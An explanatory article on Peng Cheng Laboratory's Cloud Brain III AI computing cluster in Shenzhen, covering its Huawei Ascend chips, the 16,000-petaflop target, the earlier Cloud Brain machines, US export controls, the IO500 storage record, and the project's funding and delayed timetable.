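# Peng Cheng Cloud Brain III: the 16-exaflop AI cluster in Shenzhen built on Chinese chips

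## The laboratory, its earlier machines and the plan for a third

Peng Cheng Cloud Brain III (鹏城云脑Ⅲ) is an AI computing cluster that the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory is building in Shenzhen, southern China, with Huawei's Ascend chips. The finished machine should reach 16,000 petaflops, or 16 quintillion arithmetic operations per second, according to *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), a bulletin from the financial newswire Cailianshe (财联社). About 10,000 petaflops went into trial operation in October 2026 while construction continued, according to *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a self-published post from the infrastructure-news account 睿思网.

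### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The laboratory began as one of the first four provincial laboratories that Guangdong launched in December 2017, according to 广州日报 (2017), the Guangzhou Daily. It was based in Shenzhen and dedicated to cyberspace science and technology. The Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology led it, and its partners included Tsinghua and Peking universities, the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, a state aerospace group, Tencent, ZTE and Huawei. Huawei, whose chips the Cloud Brain machines now use, was therefore a partner before any of the machines were built.

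The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. They also paid for it, according to IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range*, which condenses a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

Its national status is less clear. The province said in 2017 that it wanted its new laboratories to be a reserve team for future national laboratories. MERICS now treats Peng Cheng as part of China's national laboratory system, but cites no decision conferring that title. It seems safest to call it a laboratory founded by the province and the city that does national work.

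Gao Wen, a computer scientist with doctorates from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the University of Tokyo, has directed the laboratory since 2018 and also holds a chair at Peking University. The sizes the press reports for all three Cloud Brain machines come largely from his talks.

### Petaflops, precision, cards and Ascend

One petaflops is a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second on decimal numbers, and 1,000 petaflops make one exaflops. Chinese reports often shorten petaflops to "P". Speed ratings are comparable only at the same precision, which is the number of bits used for each number, because similar hardware can do more operations per second with fewer bits. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits (FP64). Training a neural network mostly needs only 16 (FP16, or half precision), and some newer chips can use 8.

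Newspapers have sometimes mixed up computing speeds measured at different levels of precision. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) mentioned the second machine's target of 1,000 petaflops alongside the international race for the first "exascale" supercomputer, although only the race was based on 64-bit arithmetic.

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips. The first large one, the Ascend 910, came out in 2019, followed by the 910B and 910C. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides for a United Nations programme on AI, Gao rates the original 910 at 256 teraflops (about a quarter of a petaflops) in half precision. This is a peak rating, the speed the chip would reach if it worked at its maximum all the time. Reports on clusters tend to count "cards" instead of chips. A card is one AI accelerator and may hold more than one piece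 of silicon.

### Cloud Brain I and II

The laboratory built Cloud Brain I in 2019 on Nvidia chips, with a capacity of 120 petaflops. Gao gave that figure, which China Economic Review reported in *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. According to Gao's slides, the Ascend 910 is twice as fast as Nvidia's V100, which was then the usual choice for training. If the laboratory used V100s, Cloud Brain I would have had, by a rough estimate, somewhat over 900 chips.

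Cloud Brain II followed almost at once, with a different supplier. It was built on Huawei's Atlas 900, a ready-made cluster that combines Ascend AI chips with Kunpeng general-purpose processors. The first phase, in late 2019, had 100 petaflops, slightly less than the Nvidia machine, and SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* gave 1,000 petaflops as the goal for the next year. In September 2020 the equipment moved to a 3,011-square-metre site in an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. According to Shenzhen Daily, the laboratory planned to reach the goal with four Atlas 900 clusters and to start tests that October.

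Gao's slides, a first-hand source, list 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, 2,048 Kunpeng processors and 64 petabytes of storage for this machine. At 256 teraflops per Ascend chip, the total is 1,049 petaflops, so the "1,000 petaflops" in press reports is the chips' combined half-precision peak. The slides also mention links between 512 nodes, which works out to eight Ascend chips and four Kunpeng processors per node.

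The designers had also changed the processors and the network, along with the AI chips. Each node had four Kunpeng processors instead of two of the x86 type that Intel and AMD make. The two data links in each node went from 25 to 100 gigabits per second each, and a wider network let all nodes exchange data at full speed, compared with half speed in the earlier design. The faster links matter because a large training job spends much of its time moving data between chips, and slow links waste a cluster's rated speed.

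The slides cite Cloud Brain II's results from the June 2021 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a standard model. A group of 1,024 Ascend 910 chips trained an image-recognition network in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 for the same number of Nvidia A100s. The Ascend group took 12% longer, which is respectable given that its peak rating was 18% lower. The slides also rank Cloud Brain II first in a language test with 256 chips, at 2.69 minutes, but that ranking deserves less weight because the Nvidia times used for comparison come from the benchmark's previous round.

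Cloud Brain II also did well in IO500, an international ranking of how fast computing systems read, write and manage stored files. The laboratory ran the test with Tsinghua University and Huawei, and Shenzhen Government Online reported a score four times higher than the previous year's champion. IO500 does not measure arithmetic speed, so the result cannot be used to check the petaflops figure.

### What the second machine did

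The best-documented job on Huawei's chips from this period is the training of PanGu-α, a Chinese language model described in *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021). According to Gao's slides, it was trained on Cloud Brain II. The largest version had about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. The team reduced 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese training data and ran the job on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, half of the full machine.

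The main difficulty was memory. Storing the largest model took around 750 gigabytes, and training needed several times that, while a single chip of the day held 30 to 40. The team therefore cut the model up to match the wiring:

- The 64 layers of the model went into 16 stages of four layers, one stage to a server.
- Inside each server, where links are fastest, the chips split the arithmetic of each layer between them in eight slices.
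- Sixteen copies of this arrangement worked in parallel on different portions of the text, and swapped results over the slower links between racks.

Eight times 16 times 16 is 2,048, the number of chips. Huawei's AI framework, MindSpore, handled the division, so the chips and the framework came from the same Chinese company.

PanGu-α is good but incomplete evidence of what the machine could do. The largest model predicted unseen text better than the smaller versions. Its perplexity, an error measure where lower is better, was 15.6, against 17.7 for the version with 13 billion parameters and 19.3 for the one with 2.6 billion. But the team moved the job from 2,048 chips to 1,024 partway through, to free the rest for other experiments. The error was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues call the models "under-trained". Their tests on question answering, reading and similar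 tasks covered only the two smaller versions. The run showed that by 2021 a Huawei system could hold and train a model of GPT-3's size, but not whether it could train one to a competitive standard.

Gao's slides list other models from the same programme: Dasheng for vision, Changxi for mixed media, Tongyan for translation between many languages and Tongtu for graph networks, which work on data about links between things. A later language model is PengCheng-Mind, which labindex's *PCL*, an online directory that gives no sources, lists as the laboratory's flagship. According to MERICS, the laboratory's Cloud Brain also helped Huawei and Baidu to train language models and, more recently, ran the R1 model of the Chinese company DeepSeek on Chinese chips.

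Part of the work was persuading programmers to adapt AI code for Ascend chips, since most of it is written for Nvidia hardware and doesn't run well on Ascend without changes. Between March and June 2021, the laboratory's open-source community held three events at which programmers converted more than 70 models. By Gao's count, these made up over 60% of all the converted models in MindSpore's public library, which suggests that little software had been adapted outside the laboratory's community.

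### The announcement of November 2023

On 3 November 2023, at an AI forum at Peking University in Beijing, Gao announced the third machine. It would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C chip and have up to 16,000 petaflops of computing power, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). That is about 16 times the power of Cloud Brain II and more than 130 times that of Cloud Brain I. The laboratory expected to open it around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025 but missed that date.

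The announcement also said that the platform "will probably be the world's largest" for AI computing. This is better read as a statement of ambition. The reports of the talk give neither the number of chips nor the numerical precision for the "up to" 16,000 petaflops, and nobody could have checked the comparison without them. Shenzhen Daily had also called Cloud Brain II the world's largest AI computing platform in September 2020, before the tests toward its full capacity had begun.

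### From Nvidia to Huawei: the export controls

It is tempting to explain the change of supplier by US export controls alone, but the dates only partly fit. The main steps up to January 2025 were these:

- **May 2019.** The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not ship US-controlled goods without a licence.
- **May and August 2020.** Washington extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology. This hit Ascend directly, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the original 910, as Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, notes.
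- **October 2022.** The first general limits on selling advanced AI chips to China took effect. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800.
- **17 October 2023.** A revised rule caught those versions as well. The brokerage analysts 陈 and 李 (2024), in *昇腾万里，鲲鹏展翅，华为算力乘风起*, list the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among the chips that Nvidia expected the rule to affect.
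- **15 January 2025.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced tighter duties on chip manufacturers, to stop advanced chips from reaching China by indirect routes. The law firm Thompson Hine counts 16 companies that went on the Entity List the same day, partly over the risk that they would pass goods on to Huawei.

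The laboratory chose Huawei for Cloud Brain II in 2019, when it could still have bought more Nvidia chips. The United States didn't limit sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China in general until about three years later. Huawei's addition to the US Entity List that May may have added a motive, but Huawei was already a founding partner, so the first switch looks more like industrial policy than necessity. When Gao announced Cloud Brain III, the revised rule was 17 days old and covered the Nvidia chips that a cluster of this size would have needed. The plan was surely older than the rule, but by then the laboratory had little alternative to Chinese chips.

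The US has since placed restrictions on the laboratory itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng Laboratory, effective 6 January 2025, and listed the provincial cyberspace laboratory of 2017 as one of its aliases. The bureau's stated reason is that the laboratory acquired, or tried to acquire, US goods in support of China's military modernisation. The bureau gives this reason for seven Chinese organisations as a group, along with ties to hypersonic weapons research, weapons modelling and the merging of civilian and military technology, without specifying which organisation has which ties.

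Outside analysts mostly focus instead on the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The 2022 report summarised by IMR Media infers from the laboratory's partners that the Chinese military may rehearse offensive operations there. MERICS repeats the suspicion, but neither source documents a case.

The listing affects more of Cloud Brain III than its AI chips. Suppliers need a licence to send the laboratory any item covered by US export rules, and the US government refuses such licences by default. A data centre also needs general-purpose processors, memory, network equipment and commercial software. From January 2025, with the third machine still unfinished, the laboratory had to find these without ordinary access to American suppliers.

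## What the 16,000-petaflop figure means

The target of 16,000 petaflops has not changed since Gao announced it, but none of the reports that repeat it gives the numerical precision. The 2026 reports don't name the chip either. Depending on the precision and the chip, reaching the target could take anywhere from about 8,000 to more than 30,000 chips.

### The published specifications

In 2023 Gao named the Ascend 910C as the chip, Caixin reported. A June 2026 bulletin from the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) repeats the total of 16,000 petaflops but names no chip, and the October 2026 post from 睿思网 mentions only "domestic" computing power and a supernode design. A supernode is a group of dozens to thousands of AI chips linked fast enough to work much like one computer. According to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), almost every major vendor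 at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 offered supernodes, including Huawei, Sugon and Lenovo, so the term doesn't identify the supplier.

The storage is better documented. Huawei (2026) names its own OceanStor A800 as the system behind Cloud Brain III.

| Item | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity when complete | 16,000 petaflops | Stated | Caixin, Yicai |
| Capacity in trial operation, October 2026 | 10,000 petaflops | Stated | 睿思网 |
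| Layout | Supernodes of unknown size | Stated | 睿思网 |
| Storage | OceanStor A800 | Stated | Huawei |
| Chip in the 2023 plan | Ascend 910C | Stated | Caixin |
| Chip now installed | Probably the 910C | Inferred | – |
| Precision | Probably FP16 | Inferred | – |
| Number of chips when complete | About 20,500 | Inferred | – |
| Network between supernodes | – | Undisclosed | – |
| Power draw | – | Undisclosed | – |

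The 16,000 petaflops are most likely a peak rating in FP16, a 16-bit format, because the laboratory counted Cloud Brain II's 1,000 that way. The choice of the 910C also suggests a 16-bit rating. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei supernode and its chip, which the paper calls the Ascend 910 but which has the 910C's two-die design. The chip handles FP16, BF16 (another 16-bit format) and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), but has no native FP8. Petaflops count operations on decimal numbers, which rules out INT8, so a petaflops rating for this chip should be 16-bit.

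That argument fails if the laboratory has changed chips. Huawei says the newer Ascend 950 supports FP8, at 1 petaflops per chip, and reaches 2 petaflops in a 4-bit format. But Huawei first publicly showed a working supernode of 950 chips in July 2026, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). That was only three months before the 10,000 petaflops went into trial operation, so the part now running probably uses the older chip.

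The remaining 6,000 petaflops could well come from the 950. If the laboratory rated that portion in FP8, the total would combine figures measured at two different precisions, and no single kind of job could run at 16,000 petaflops, even in theory.

### How many chips the figure implies

Huawei's 384-chip supernode is rated at 300 petaflops, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). That is 0.78 petaflops per chip.

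The newspaper doesn't state the numerical precision of its 300-petaflop figure, but a test by Zuo and colleagues offers a way to check. Each chip in their supernode processed 6,688 tokens (fragments of words) of prompt text per second, or 4.45 per teraflops of its rating, which implies a rating of about 1,500 teraflops. They ran the model in INT8, an 8-bit format, so the 16-bit rating should be about half that, or 750 teraflops. Across 384 chips this comes to 289 petaflops, close enough to 300 to treat the newspaper's figure as 16-bit.

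The chip count then depends on which chip and which precision the laboratory had in mind:

| Assumption | Chips for 16,000 petaflops | Chips for 10,000 petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, FP16 | 20,500 | 12,800 |
| Ascend 950, FP8 | 16,400 | 10,200 |
| Ascend 950, FP16 at half the FP8 speed | 32,800 | 20,500 |
| Ascend 950, 4-bit | 8,200 | 5,100 |

The estimates for the Ascend 950 use Huawei's rating for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a 1,024-chip supernode, of up to 1 exaflops in FP8. The chip's FP16 speed is assumed to be half its FP8 speed, because speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles. If that assumption holds, the 950 is slower in FP16 than the older 910C.

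If built with 910C chips, the full machine would fill a little over 53 supernodes, and the part in trial operation would fill about 33. Each 910C has two dies, so the full machine would contain about 41,000 dies.

An estimate of power use is less certain. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists a 100-kilowatt power supply without specifying what it feeds. If it feeds one cabinet of 64 chips, the 256 cabinets needed in the FP8 case would have a combined supply of about 26 megawatts. That would be an upper limit for the computing cabinets, excluding storage and the cooling plant, and it doesn't apply to the 910C.

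### How a supernode links its chips

The finished machine should support research on neural networks with a trillion parameters, according to Yicai. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take up two terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. The model therefore has to be split across chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run.

Adding chips can therefore make a job slower, because the time spent moving data grows. 凤凰网科技's *WAIC最安静的展品，和750个轰鸣的机房* (2026) calls this the "communication wall" and also describes a "memory wall" that limits the size of the model. In July 2026, Peng Cheng Laboratory and an industry body, the Global Computing Consortium (全球计算联盟), published a white paper on supernodes, the proposed remedy. The white paper's central idea is a single system of memory addresses across many machines, so that software can treat them as one.

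The supernode that Zuo and colleagues describe, CloudMatrix384, is the best-documented example of Huawei's approach. Its network has two tiers of switches:

1. A node holds eight Ascend chips, four Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. All 12 processors connect to the switches on the same node.
2. Each of the seven switch chips belongs to a separate group of 16 second-tier switches, and has one link to every switch in that group.
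3. Each second-tier switch has 48 ports, one for each of the 48 nodes. Data can thus get from any chip to any other through a switch on the first node, one second-tier switch and a switch on the second node.
4. The links leaving a node have the same total capacity as the links inside it, so data doesn't have to queue on the way out.

The system takes up 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches. Bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than bandwidth inside a node, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

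A supernode lets engineers split each layer of a model across more than eight chips during training. The PanGu-α team could use only the eight chips of one server for each layer. Chips that share a layer must combine their results at every layer, many times per second, and slow links between servers would have left them idle.

It also suits "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. At every layer, the chips have to send each token to the right experts and collect the results. Zuo and colleagues spread R1's experts, including extra copies, over 320 dies, with one on each, so 160 chips, or 20 nodes, work together on a single layer.

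Their evidence is of limited use here. Most of the authors work for Huawei, and their tests measured how fast the supernode answers users, not how fast it trains models. The fast network also works only within the supernode. Outside it, CloudMatrix384 uses a second, more conventional network, and a third connects it to storage and management systems.

If Cloud Brain III has 53 supernodes of this type, a training run across the whole machine would still have to use slower links between them. Engineers usually give those links the lighter traffic, as the PanGu-α team did with its 16 copies of the model. In the larger Atlas 950 design, the slower links would begin only beyond 1,024 chips. That design uses electrical links within a cabinet and optical links between cabinets because, as 陶 explains, electrical signals at these speeds degrade after about a metre.

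### Why LineShine's figure is not comparable

LineShine, another new machine in Shenzhen, at the city's National Supercomputing Centre, took first place in the June 2026 edition of TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, with 2.198 exaflops. Cloud Brain III's figure of 16 exaflops is about seven times as high, mostly because it is counted differently.

LineShine's score is its measured speed in solving a system of 37.6 million linear equations with 64-bit arithmetic. That speed was 80% of the machine's theoretical peak, which TOP500 lists as 2.736 exaflops. Cloud Brain III's 16,000-petaflop figure is almost certainly a theoretical peak at a lower precision.

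A fairer comparison uses LineShine's peak at the same precision. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives that peak as 2.7 exaflops in FP64, 5.4 in FP32 and 11 in FP16. If Cloud Brain III's rating is also in FP16, the finished machine's peak would be about 1.5 times LineShine's. The 10 exaflops now in trial operation would be slightly below LineShine's peak.

Even this comparison is weak evidence of which machine is better for AI. LineShine has no separate AI chips and runs everything on general-purpose processors with built-in matrix units. On a benchmark that allows lower precision for part of the work, it reached 7.92 exaflops and came fourth. TOP500 calls this a "comparatively modest" gain over LineShine's 64-bit score and sees it as a sign that the machine lacks dedicated low-precision hardware.

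Dongarra describes LineShine as a machine for both simulation and AI, but Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, calls it an "FP64-first system". Lockwood suspects that its matrix units suit irregular physics problems better than the very large matrices of language models. The benchmark results favour Lockwood's reading, although the machine can clearly do some AI work.

The reverse comparison is even harder. The number formats that Zuo and colleagues list for the Ascend chip don't include FP64, so a cluster of these chips may have no meaningful TOP500 score.

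A computer's peak rating can be far higher than the speed it reaches on some workloads. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, less than 1% of its 64-bit peak.

### The storage record of June 2026

The only published benchmark result for Cloud Brain III is for its storage. In June 2026 it scored 603,334 in IO500, 2.8 times the previous record. Training needs fast storage because the chips must read enormous datasets and regularly save the state of the model, and they sit idle if the files arrive too slowly.

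An IO500 score combines two kinds of speed. Four tests measure bandwidth, the volume of data that the system can write or read per second. In the easy version each process has its own file, and in the hard one all of them write small, interleaved records to one shared file, as LLNL's *IO500* explains. Eight more tests measure how many operations per second the system can do on very large numbers of small files, such as creating, finding and deleting them. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of each group, so that one very fast test can't dominate, and then combines the two means:

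Score = √(bandwidth in GiB/s × file operations in thousands per second)

Huawei reports 8,291 GiB/s and 43.9 billion operations per second. The published score is the square root of the product of these two figures, with operations counted in thousands.

Under this formula, doubling either number raises the score by 41%, even though a thousand more file operations per second are usually much easier to achieve than another gigabyte per second. Lockwood, who once maintained one of the benchmark's components, considers the combined score close to meaningless for this reason and recommends looking at the individual results instead.

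Cloud Brain III owes its record mainly to file operations. Each of the 79,680 processes, spread across 664 compute nodes, completed about 550,000 operations per second, or one every two microseconds. That pace suggests the system handled many of them in a cache or in batches. Huawei credits a multi-level cache, among other features, for its speed with small files.

The bandwidth result is less surprising given the system's design. 科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) describes a system in which control commands and data take separate paths. The storage units share network cards to increase bandwidth, and data processing units (DPUs), chips that manage network and storage traffic, pass data straight to the solid-state drives. One enclosure can move 500 gigabytes per second, and the whole system can move over 100 terabytes per second.

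The measured 8,291 GiB/s equals about 8.9 terabytes per second, which is roughly what 18 enclosures should deliver but less than a tenth of the 100-terabyte-per-second total. The two figures are compatible, because the measurement averages easy and hard tests and the laboratory may have tested only part of the storage. But the total is so far a design figure. The measured speed is still impressive, since saving a ten-terabyte model state would take little more than a second.

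Cloud Brain III took first place on the IO500's Research List, which covers experimental configurations, and on the Full List, which includes the Research List. Sugon says its ParaStor F9000, another Chinese system, led the Production List, which covers systems in regular service. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) points out that record attempts often use exclusive configurations that few customers could afford. The IO500 organisers describe part of the benchmark as a "hero run", with settings chosen to get the highest possible speed.

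Cloud Brain II scored 7,044 in 2020, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020), so the new score is about 86 times as high. That ratio doesn't measure how much better the storage is for users. Lockwood notes that the meaning of a score changes over time because new hardware improves file operations faster than bandwidth. Scores also depend on the number of machines in the test. Cloud Brain II scored only 1,130 when the rules limited it to ten client nodes.

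IO500 doesn't test the links between AI chips either, or how the storage performs when several demanding jobs use it at once. We also can't tell from the 664 compute nodes how many chips the laboratory had installed by June. If each were a CloudMatrix-type node with eight Ascend chips, the laboratory would have had at least 5,312 chips, enough for about 4,150 petaflops. But Huawei doesn't describe the nodes, and ordinary servers without AI chips can also run the benchmark.

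## Funding, construction and the timetable

Shenzhen's planners list the project as the "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" network intelligence major science and technology infrastructure (“鹏城云脑”网络智能重大科技基础设施), without the number III. The name almost certainly refers to the third machine, because the city's list for 2024 has a separate entry for an extension of Cloud Brain II.

### Official status and site

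"National major science and technology infrastructure" is the Chinese state's category for large research facilities approved under its five-year plans. Citing the city government's news account, Yicai reported in June 2026 that Cloud Brain III is Shenzhen's only entry in the national list for 2021–2025. Cailian Press (财联社) published the same statement within minutes, so the two reports probably share a source. The project's official name alone is weaker evidence of national rank, because Shenzhen also calls its brain research and synthetic biology centres "major science and technology infrastructure".

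According to both reports, the finished machine will be the largest single facility in China for research on trillion-parameter models. That is a narrower claim than Gao made in 2023, when he expected the machine to be the world's largest platform for AI computing.

The site is Guangming Science City, a research district in the north-west of Shenzhen. According to *首批大科学装置组团接单* (深圳特区报, 2026), a report in the city's Communist Party newspaper, seven large facilities share a core area of six square kilometres. They include Cloud Brain III, an X-ray laser and the second phase of the National Supercomputing Centre, which houses LineShine. *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (人民网, 2026) calls the two computers the district's "super twin brains".

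The district is still building shared infrastructure. *深圳大科学装置集群配套项目隧道贯通* (深圳新闻网, 2026) reports that in September 2026 workers finished digging a 747-metre tunnel for the facilities. Once complete, the project should free land above ground and secure the power supply for important research projects. It appears to be the scheme in the city's lists to move seven high-voltage circuits, including a pair of 220-kilovolt lines. The report doesn't mention Cloud Brain III, but the machine is one of the facilities the scheme is meant to support.

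### Three years of project lists

Shenzhen publishes a list of its major building and investment projects every year. The 2024 list, *深圳市2024年重大项目清单*, issued by the city's planning commission (深圳市发展和改革委员会), has two entries for Cloud Brain III. One is for the facility itself, under the laboratory's name. The other is for its buildings and related construction, under the laboratory and a local development company, 深圳市光明科学城发展建设有限公司. Both entries appear again in 深圳市政府's *深圳市2025年重大项目清单* and the commission's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*.

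The separate entry for civil works is therefore at least two years older than the 2026 list and doesn't indicate a new phase of building. It does suggest that construction was unfinished when the city drew up that list, about a year after the machine was due to open. The supercomputing centre, a rough comparison, also had separate entries for equipment and civil works in 2024 and 2025, but only its equipment entry remains among the city's research facilities in 2026. LineShine topped the world ranking in June 2026.

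This evidence is limited because a project can stay on the list after it starts operating. The brain research and synthetic biology centres are both on the 2026 list, yet 深圳特区报 counts them among the facilities already serving users. The lists also don't show how much of a project is finished.

The city's project lists offer some evidence on the laboratory's unclear national status. The 2024 list calls it Peng Cheng Laboratory, the 2025 list uses both that name and Peng Cheng National Laboratory (鹏城国家实验室), and the 2026 list uses only the second name for these two entries. City planners, at least, now call it a national laboratory, although a project list does not grant that title.

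### Approval and money

A place in a five-year plan is only the first step towards construction. China's Regulation on Government Investment, in force since July 2019, sets out the usual route for projects that the state pays for directly:

1. The host institution submits a proposal that explains why the project is needed.
2. It then prepares a feasibility study, which examines the technical and economic case and includes a first estimate of the cost.
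3. A preliminary design follows, with a detailed budget. Once the authorities approve the budget, it normally caps what the project may spend. If it exceeds the earlier estimate by more than 10%, they can ask for a new feasibility study.
4. After construction, the project has to pass an acceptance inspection and settle its final accounts.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, leads the process for national research facilities, working with other ministries. Central and local governments commonly share the cost, and local governments often provide the land and buildings. The host institution runs the facility and may also contribute money.

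It is unclear how the parties divided the cost of Cloud Brain III. The two entries in the city's lists would fit separate budgets for the computers and the buildings, but the lists name only the projects and the organisations responsible. They give no sums for any project, so the missing figure is not a sign of special secrecy about this one. Guangdong and Shenzhen paid to set up the laboratory, so some local funding is likely, but that doesn't show how much the central government contributed.

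The press reports on the machine also give no total budget, approved feasibility estimate or contract value. If a figure does appear, it may cover only part of the project. A construction contract could leave out the AI chips, probably the most expensive part, while an equipment contract could leave out the building and its power and cooling systems. The total can't be estimated from chip prices, because the laboratory hasn't said how many chips it is buying or on what terms.

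### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2023 | Gao announces the machine; the laboratory expects to open it around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025 | Caixin |
| 2024 | The city lists the facility, its civil works and an extension of Cloud Brain II | 深圳市发展和改革委员会 |
| 2025 | The facility and its civil works return to the list | 深圳市政府 |
| 2026 | Both entries appear for a third year | 深圳市发展和改革委员会 |
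| June 2026 | The storage system sets a world record | Yicai |
| July 2026 | A report on the district's facilities doesn't name the machine among the first in use | 深圳特区报 |
| September 2026 | Workers break through the tunnel for the district's facilities | 深圳新闻网 |
| 15–16 October 2026 | A conference in Shenzhen coincides with news that 10,000 petaflops are in trial operation | 睿思网 |

The extension of Cloud Brain II had its own entry in 2024, without a stated capacity, but doesn't appear among the research facilities in the two later lists. The laboratory may have finished it, dropped it or merged it with another project.

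### What began in October 2026

The October news came at the second World Computing Network Conference (世界算力网大会). Two days later, 睿思网 reported that 10,000 petaflops of Chinese computing power had formally gone online for trial operation, which moved the project into a stage of "building while operating" (边建设、边运营).

The post is weak evidence for the most important date in the project's history because it names neither a speaker nor a document. Its account is still plausible, since the storage test in June shows that a lot of equipment was already in place.

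Three terms help to show how far the project has come:

- **Trial operation** means that equipment is running, and perhaps doing useful work, before the project has passed its final inspection. Operators use this period to find faulty parts and adjust the software.
- **Partial capacity** means that only some of the planned computing power is available. Here it is 10,000 of 16,000 petaflops, or 62.5%.
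- **Completion** means that the full 16,000 petaflops are installed and the project has passed its acceptance inspection.

By these definitions, Cloud Brain III was in trial operation at partial capacity in October 2026 and was not complete. The 62.5% figure refers only to rated computing power, not to how much of the construction was finished, how much of the budget was spent, or how much of the machine users could book.

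Even so, the part in trial operation has about ten times the rated power of Cloud Brain II, if the laboratory measures both the same way. The remaining 6,000 petaflops would equal six more machines the size of Cloud Brain II. The post gives no date for this remaining capacity, and as of early December 2026 the laboratory doesn't appear to have announced completion.

### The length of the delay and its possible causes

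The length of the delay depends on what the laboratory meant by "open" and "the start of 2025". If "open" meant first use, the machine opened in October 2026, about 21 months late counting from the beginning of January 2025, or about 18 months late counting from the end of March, the most generous reading of "the start of 2025". If "open" meant full capacity, the delay had reached 20 to 23 months by early December 2026 and was still growing.

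The original schedule allowed 14 to 17 months from Gao's announcement to the opening, but the facility took just over 35 months to reach even partial capacity. The five-year plan under which the state listed the facility ended in December 2025, before trial operation began.

No report on the project explains the delay, and most don't mention it. There are three possible explanations, some better supported than others.

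Late construction is the explanation that best fits the record. Cloud Brain II moved into an industrial park in Nanshan, while Cloud Brain III needed civil works large enough to have their own entry in three annual lists. However, the lists don't show when the building was ready for equipment.

Power supply is harder to assess. Workers broke through the tunnel only about five weeks before the October conference, and it would still have needed cables and other equipment. If 10,000 petaflops of capacity were running by mid-October, the power probably came by another route. The tunnel could matter more for the remaining 6,000.

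The third possibility is a shortage of chips or other parts caused by US export controls. The US restrictions on the laboratory itself took effect on 6 January 2025, during the period when the machine was due to open. They can hardly explain why a cluster due then wasn't nearly ready, though they may have slowed the work afterwards. Earlier controls on Huawei and its chip manufacturers could have had an effect sooner, but no report on the project says they did.

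### Intended users

According to 睿思网, Cloud Brain III is meant for training Chinese large language models and for research on "dedicated networks for scientific intelligence" (科学智能专网). 睿思网 doesn't define these networks, but they probably link computers and data for AI-based science. 财联社 describes the storage system as suitable for AI research, supercomputing and large-scale data analysis, though Ascend chips may not suit 64-bit simulations.

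The reports name no outside users and give no prices for computing time or rules for allocating it. Applicants may resemble the users of Guangming's other facilities. The first of these to open, which cover materials, brain research and synthetic biology, have together served more than 500 users, including universities, research institutes and companies, according to 深圳特区报.

Shenzhen has had rules on sharing research facilities and instruments since 2022, but the newspaper says they could be improved considerably. The standing committee of the city's legislature therefore plans to adopt a formal decision on access. That decision could determine whether Cloud Brain III mainly serves the laboratory and its partners or becomes a public facility in practice.

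### The China Computing Network

Some users may reach the machine through the China Computing Network (中国算力网), a project to connect computing centres so they can share work. In principle, a user submits a job to the network, and software sends it to a centre with suitable chips and free capacity. Links between cities are too slow for the centres to work as one computer, so the network is better suited to distributing separate jobs.

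Peng Cheng Laboratory published its research plan for the network in May 2022, according to 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), a publicity article for a conference that the laboratory co-hosted. The first phase went online a month later. It connected more than 20 public AI computing centres with a combined capacity of 2,300 petaflops, and the Cloud Brain was its core node. If that total included Cloud Brain II, its 1,000 petaflops made up over 40% of the network's capacity. The part of Cloud Brain III now in trial operation has more than four times the capacity of the entire 2022 network.

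According to 睿思网's October post, the third machine will become "one of the core nodes" of the network. Since this is a future step, the post is not evidence that outside users can already send jobs to the machine through the network.

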